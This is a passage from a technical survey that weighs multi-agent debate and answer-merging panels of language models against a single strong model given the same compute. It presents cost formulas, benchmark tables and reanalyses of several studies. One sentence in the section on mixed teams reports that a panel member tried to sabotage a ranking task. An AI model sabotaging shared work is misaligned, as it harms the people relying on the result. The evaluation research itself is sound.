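Selective debate kept about two thirds of the rescues and only a fifth of the breakages, which raised precision, the share of these changes that were rescues, from 61 to 84 percent. Much of this improvement depended on the self-critique. When an ordinary step-by-step answer replaced it, selective debate averaged 83.6 percent accuracy, less than debating every time.

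The accuracy gain also depends heavily on the school maths problems of GSM8K, where selective debate scored 84.8 percent and constant debate 76.4. On the other five tests, selective debate led by only 0.4 points. Single answers on GSM8K were right only 71.3 percent of the time, whereas Wu, Song and colleagues measured 91.5 percent with the small Qwen3-8B. Fan and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, so some apparent rescues may be answers the model had failed to finish.

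The saving in tokens is better established. With Gemini, selective debate used 64 percent fewer tokens than constant debate, and with GPT-5 nano and Qwen 3.0 it used over 90 percent fewer. It also scored slightly higher with all three. The network estimates from the model's wording when the first answer is unreliable, so it will miss errors that the model states fluently and without hesitation. Fan and colleagues suggest this is why it skipped about half of the useful debates on the exam questions of MMLU. They did not test it on the strongest models of the time.

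## Comparison with one strong model at the same cost

A panel that beats a single answer may owe its lead to the extra computation, which one strong model could have used instead.

### What a fair test needs

The panel should be compared with its own best model, since anyone who can run the panel can also run that model alone. Ideally the experimenter picks this model using a separate set of questions, because the highest score on the test itself is probably inflated a little by chance. The single model also needs equally good instructions, the same documents and tools, and as much computation as the whole panel. It may use that computation for one long chain of reasoning, for many samples and a vote, or for a mixture of the two.

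A comparison with unequal computation can still support a conclusion in one direction, as *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) explains. If a panel does no better than a method that used no more computation, the test rules out a gain from communication. A test can show that communication helped only if the other method used at least as much computation as the panel. The first case applies to Choi and colleagues' tests, where the vote that beat debate used no more computation because it counted only the debaters' first answers.

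Detecting a small difference in accuracy between two systems takes many questions. If exactly one of the two systems is right on 15 percent of the questions, a lead of two percentage points is statistically significant only with about 1,400 questions. Several of the tests below used 100 to 250 questions.

### Counting the cost

Suppose K members each write T answers, one at the start and one in each round of debate. Before each revision, a member reads the latest answers of the other K − 1. If a question takes c tokens and an answer ℓ tokens, one independent sample costs c + ℓ, and the whole debate costs as many tokens as

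$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r, \qquad r=\frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

samples. Five members who go through three rounds of debate write 20 answers and read 60, so k = 20 + 60r. With a question of 100 tokens and answers of 300, r is 0.75 and the debate uses as many tokens as 65 samples.

Reading is cheaper than writing because a model can process a whole prompt at once but writes its answer one token at a time. If a token read costs a fifth as much as a token written, the same debate costs as much as 31 samples, or 20 if reading is free.

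The comparison is therefore with a vote over at least 20 samples from the single model. Using 65 samples instead of 20 may make little difference, since most of the gain from voting comes from the first few. A model that benefits from long reasoning may do better by using the whole budget on one answer.

### Five debate methods against simpler ones

Smit and colleagues (2024) found, mainly on medical questions, that debate did not reliably beat other ways of combining answers. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested this more widely in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They ran five published debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each method made about six model calls per question.

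The averages below are for GPT-4o-mini on the seven benchmarks with answers that a program can count. The other two are programming tests.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 74.0% |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 79.0% |
| Vote over step-by-step answers | 80.4% |
| Original debate (Du and colleagues) | 77.7% |
| ChatEval | 78.2% |
| AgentVerse | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 75.4% |
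| Multi-Persona | 71.3% |

Four of the five methods beat a direct answer, the baseline many earlier papers used, but none beat a single answer from a model told to think step by step. A debate can therefore appear to help only because the single model it is compared with had a worse prompt.

Each debate method was significantly better than a single step-by-step answer in fewer than 20 percent of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Debate did better on some mathematics and programming tests. With GPT-4o-mini, the original debate method scored 75.4 percent on the competition problems of MATH, compared with 74.0 for the vote. AgentVerse scored 85.6 percent on one programming test with the same model, compared with 78.1 for a step-by-step answer. Zhang and colleagues write that the original debate method trailed step-by-step answers on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but in their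 results it scored higher on both mathematical ones.

They then let each debater draw its answers at random from two different models, and every method improved. They measured this improvement against the average of the two models' separate results, but a user would run the better model. Debate with mixed models averaged 76.7 percent over the nine benchmarks, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0 percent with one step-by-step answer.

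Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the results of nine studies, including this one. In 123 comparisons where a panel beat a single answer and the study also reported a vote, the vote matched or beat the panel 53 times. In most of those 53, the panel's lead over the single answer was small enough to be due to chance. In 474 comparisons with either a vote or a rival on a matched budget, panels scored 4.2 points lower on average and won about a quarter of the time. Six of the nine studies were designed to check earlier claims about panels, so these averages don't represent the whole literature.

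### One model with the whole thinking budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* gives one model as many reasoning tokens as the whole panel is allowed. It tests four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The panels debate, divide the question into steps or subtasks, take different roles, or have a judge pick among independent answers.

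At every budget above 100 tokens, the single model was the best system or statistically tied with the best. At 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0 percent, compared with 38.0 for debate and 37.6 for a chain of members working step by step. At 100 tokens, debate beat the single model by 37.0 percent to 29.0, but the models hardly reasoned with so few tokens.

Debate did beat a single call with Gemini 2.5 Pro at a budget of 500 tokens, by 6.0 points on one set of questions and 4.4 on the other. Debate may have used more reasoning there, because Gemini does not keep closely to a requested budget. Its visible reasoning stopped well short of the limit in a single call, while several calls together produced more. The budget also excluded the tokens that panel members spent reading each other's messages, which favours debate whichever model is used.

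The paper supports its result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single model can read, and M the messages that panel members write from C. The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and

$$I(Y;C)\;\ge\;I(Y;M)$$

because rewriting a text can't add information about the answer. An ideal reader of C would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of M. Real models overlook things in long prompts, and the paper expects panels to catch up when the prompt is long or full of distractions. The theorem also ignores computation. Writing messages gives a model more steps in which to work out the answer, so, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, nothing follows about whether debate or voting does better with equal tokens.

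Communication can help more when each member holds information that the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of Llama 3.1-8B that had to choose the best of four candidates. All five saw the evidence that favoured a wrong candidate, but each saw only part of the evidence for the right one. The copies chose the right candidate 18.2 percent of the time when they debated, compared with 1.0 percent for a vote over 30 answers written without communication. But random guessing would have scored 25 percent, and one copy that saw all the evidence scored 92.5 percent with about a thirtieth of the tokens. Stronger models might share their evidence better, but there is little reason to divide the evidence when one model can receive all of it.

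### Ten copies that debate or work alone

In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten copies of a model either debated or revised their answers alone. In both conditions, the copies answered, revised twice and voted. The study used exam questions in five difficult subjects (MMLU-Hard) and school mathematics problems (GSM-Hard).

| Model | GSM-Hard, debate | GSM-Hard, alone | MMLU-Hard, debate | MMLU-Hard, alone |
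|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Private revision did better than debate in all six cases, though both of Llama's differences could be due to chance. Debate used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, and nearly all of the extra tokens were for reading. Since private revision did better with fewer tokens, the unequal budgets don't weaken the result.

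One short answer from Qwen scored 25.6 percent on GSM-Hard. Debate seems to add 33 points to that score, but the copies that worked alone added slightly more with the same number of attempts.

In debates on MMLU-Hard, copies of Qwen adopted the most common answer from the previous round 85.5 percent of the time. This figure probably includes copies that already held that answer, because only 12.9 percent of right answers became wrong and 18.9 percent of wrong ones became right.

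The largest gap between coverage and the accuracy of the final answer was 32.3 points, for Ministral on GSM-Hard. At least one copy was right at the end of 53.0 percent of debates, but the vote returned the right answer in only 20.7 percent. Ministral's answers on this test were limited to 350 tokens, and the paper attributes much of the model's poor performance under that limit to unfinished answers. On MMLU-Hard, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, the gaps were still 14 to 24 points.

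The ten private copies are still a panel, although they don't communicate. The paper also tested a single copy with ten times the usual output limit and an instruction to check its work. This copy did about as well as the debate or better, using a fraction of the tokens, and scored 6 points higher than the debate with Qwen on MMLU-Hard.

### Six different models or the best one six times

A panel whose answers are merged by a chairman can be compared with the same chairman merging several answers from the panel's best model. Wang and colleagues found that their Mixture-of-Agents system worked better with several different models than with one model repeated. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* repeats the test with the same six models and the same chairman. On AlpacaEval 2.0, merging one answer from each model won 59.1 percent of comparisons, while merging six answers from WizardLM, the strongest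 member, won 65.7 percent. The earlier experiment may have repeated a weaker model.

The paper then uses three small specialist models, one each for general knowledge, code and mathematics. Across one test per subject, merging six answers from the matching specialist averaged 62.7 percent, while the best of 13 mixtures of models averaged 60.0 percent. Choosing the matching specialist requires knowing the subject of each question in advance. Without that knowledge, the same model would have to be used for every subject, and merging six answers from the best all-rounder averaged 59.7 percent. Two mixtures beat that, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

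To separate the effects of quality and variety, the paper fits the equation

$$t=\alpha q+\beta d+\gamma$$

to about 70 mixtures for each test. Here t is the accuracy of the merged answer, q is the members' average accuracy and d is the effective number of different answers they gave, with q and d both measured in standard deviations. An increase of one standard deviation in quality went with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, and the same increase in variety with 1.4 to 2.8 points. Variety therefore helps, but adding weaker models to get it can cost more than it gains.

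Adding a second model is safer when it is about as strong as the first. In a test on exam questions that started with 30 merged answers from Qwen2-7B, adding answers from the equally accurate Llama 3.1-8B raised accuracy by about 2 points. Adding answers from a model that was 5 points less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

### Budgets at which panels win

The strongest evidence for panels comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested copies of Llama 3.1-70B on 1,000 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, with budgets of up to about 20 times the compute needed for one answer.

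| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | – | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 members, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 5 members, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Voting was the best choice up to about three times the cost of a single answer. Beyond that, merging answers in layers did better, and it achieved most of its gain at about five times the cost of a single answer. Voting stopped improving at around ten samples. A model that repeatedly criticised and revised its own answer scored lower than one that answered once, so self-revision is an unreliable alternative.

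Wunderlich and colleagues measure cost as estimated running time. For each part of the work, they count the time of the slower process, either the arithmetic or loading the model's weights from memory. The hardware loads the weights once to read a prompt but repeatedly to write an answer, so reading other panel members' answers adds little time. A comparison that counts every token equally is less favorable to panels because it counts reading as much as writing.

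Each accuracy has a margin of about three points, so the 2.7-point lead over voting is uncertain. Debate and merging also had two settings to vary, while voting had one, which gave them more chances of scoring high by luck. But merging also did well on a second benchmark and with a smaller model, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured cost in tokens and obtained a different result with Llama 3.1-8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Five copies that debated scored 56.7 percent, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1 percent with fewer tokens. That difference is compatible with the small lead for debate in the larger study. But merging answers in two layers scored 7.2 points below voting with the same number of tokens (95 percent interval 2.8 to 11.8 points below), which contradicts the larger study. The experiments differed in model size, cost measure and number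 of layers, and it isn't clear which of these matters.

A better model was worth more than any panel design. No panel of 8-billion-parameter models reached 53 percent in the tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, although the largest cost more to run than one answer from the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 64.3. Adding the large model as chairman barely helped:

| Members | Small chairman | Large chairman |
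|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 51.2% | 52.9% |
| Five large models | 69.6% | 71.4% |

The large chairman scored 11 points lower with five small members than it would have alone. Adding two small members to three large ones also lowered the score, from 70.1 percent to 67.5 percent.

### Mixed teams and their best member

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* tests stronger models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Teams of four different models discussed each question freely for four rounds and then voted. The baseline was the best member's single answer, which took far less compute.

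| Benchmark | Team | Best member | Team told who the expert is | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The team scored below its best member on all five benchmarks, but each benchmark had only 100 questions, and four of the five differences were two questions or fewer. The paper's headline loss of up to 41.1 percent is relative to coverage, a score that no actual member achieved. The teams also deliberately included weak models, which makes the best member harder to match.

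When the researchers told the team which member had the most expertise on each question, the team beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. They identified that expert from the correct answers, so a real team would not have this information. The result shows that members could use an expert's knowledge on exam questions, but teams failed to follow a known expert on other tasks, such as ranking survival equipment, and larger teams did worse than smaller ones. Teams tended to compromise, which also protected them when one member tried to sabotage the ranking.

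### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, or from commercial models that are one to two years old. The council of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 is more recent, but Claude, which roughly matched it with a single answer, was not tested with the council's larger budget.

Results from older models may not carry over to newer ones. Newer models can reason for much longer before answering, which makes the single model stronger. They may also be better at recognising a good argument, which would help the panel. A useful test would compare a panel of late-2026 models with its best member at the same cost, on a thousand or more questions that the best member often gets wrong.

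| Task | Panel | Rival | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, common-sense and mathematics questions | Original debate, copies of GPT-4o-mini | Vote over step-by-step answers | Rival ahead, 80.4% to 77.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Questions that combine several facts | Five designs, copies of one model | One model with the same thinking budget | Rival best or level, except at 100 tokens | *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* |
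| Evidence split between members | Debate, five copies of an 8B model | One copy with all the evidence, far fewer tokens | Rival ahead, 92.5% to 18.2% | Sajjadi Mohammadabadi |
| Hard mathematics and exam questions | Debate, ten copies of a 7–8B model | The same copies revising alone, fewer tokens | Rival ahead in all six tests, two of them within chance | *The Cost of Consensus* |
| Everyday requests | Merging answers from six different models | Merging six answers from the best one | Rival ahead, 65.7% to 59.1% | *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* |
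| Exam questions | Merging in two layers, copies of an 8B model | Vote with equal tokens | Rival ahead by 7.2 points | Sajjadi Mohammadabadi |
| Exam questions | Merging in four layers, copies of a 70B model | Vote with comparable running time | Panel ahead, 71.4% to 68.7% | Wunderlich and colleagues |
| Exam, factual and mathematics questions | Free discussion, four different models | One answer from the best member | Rival ahead by 0.5 to 10.5 points, mostly within chance | *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* |
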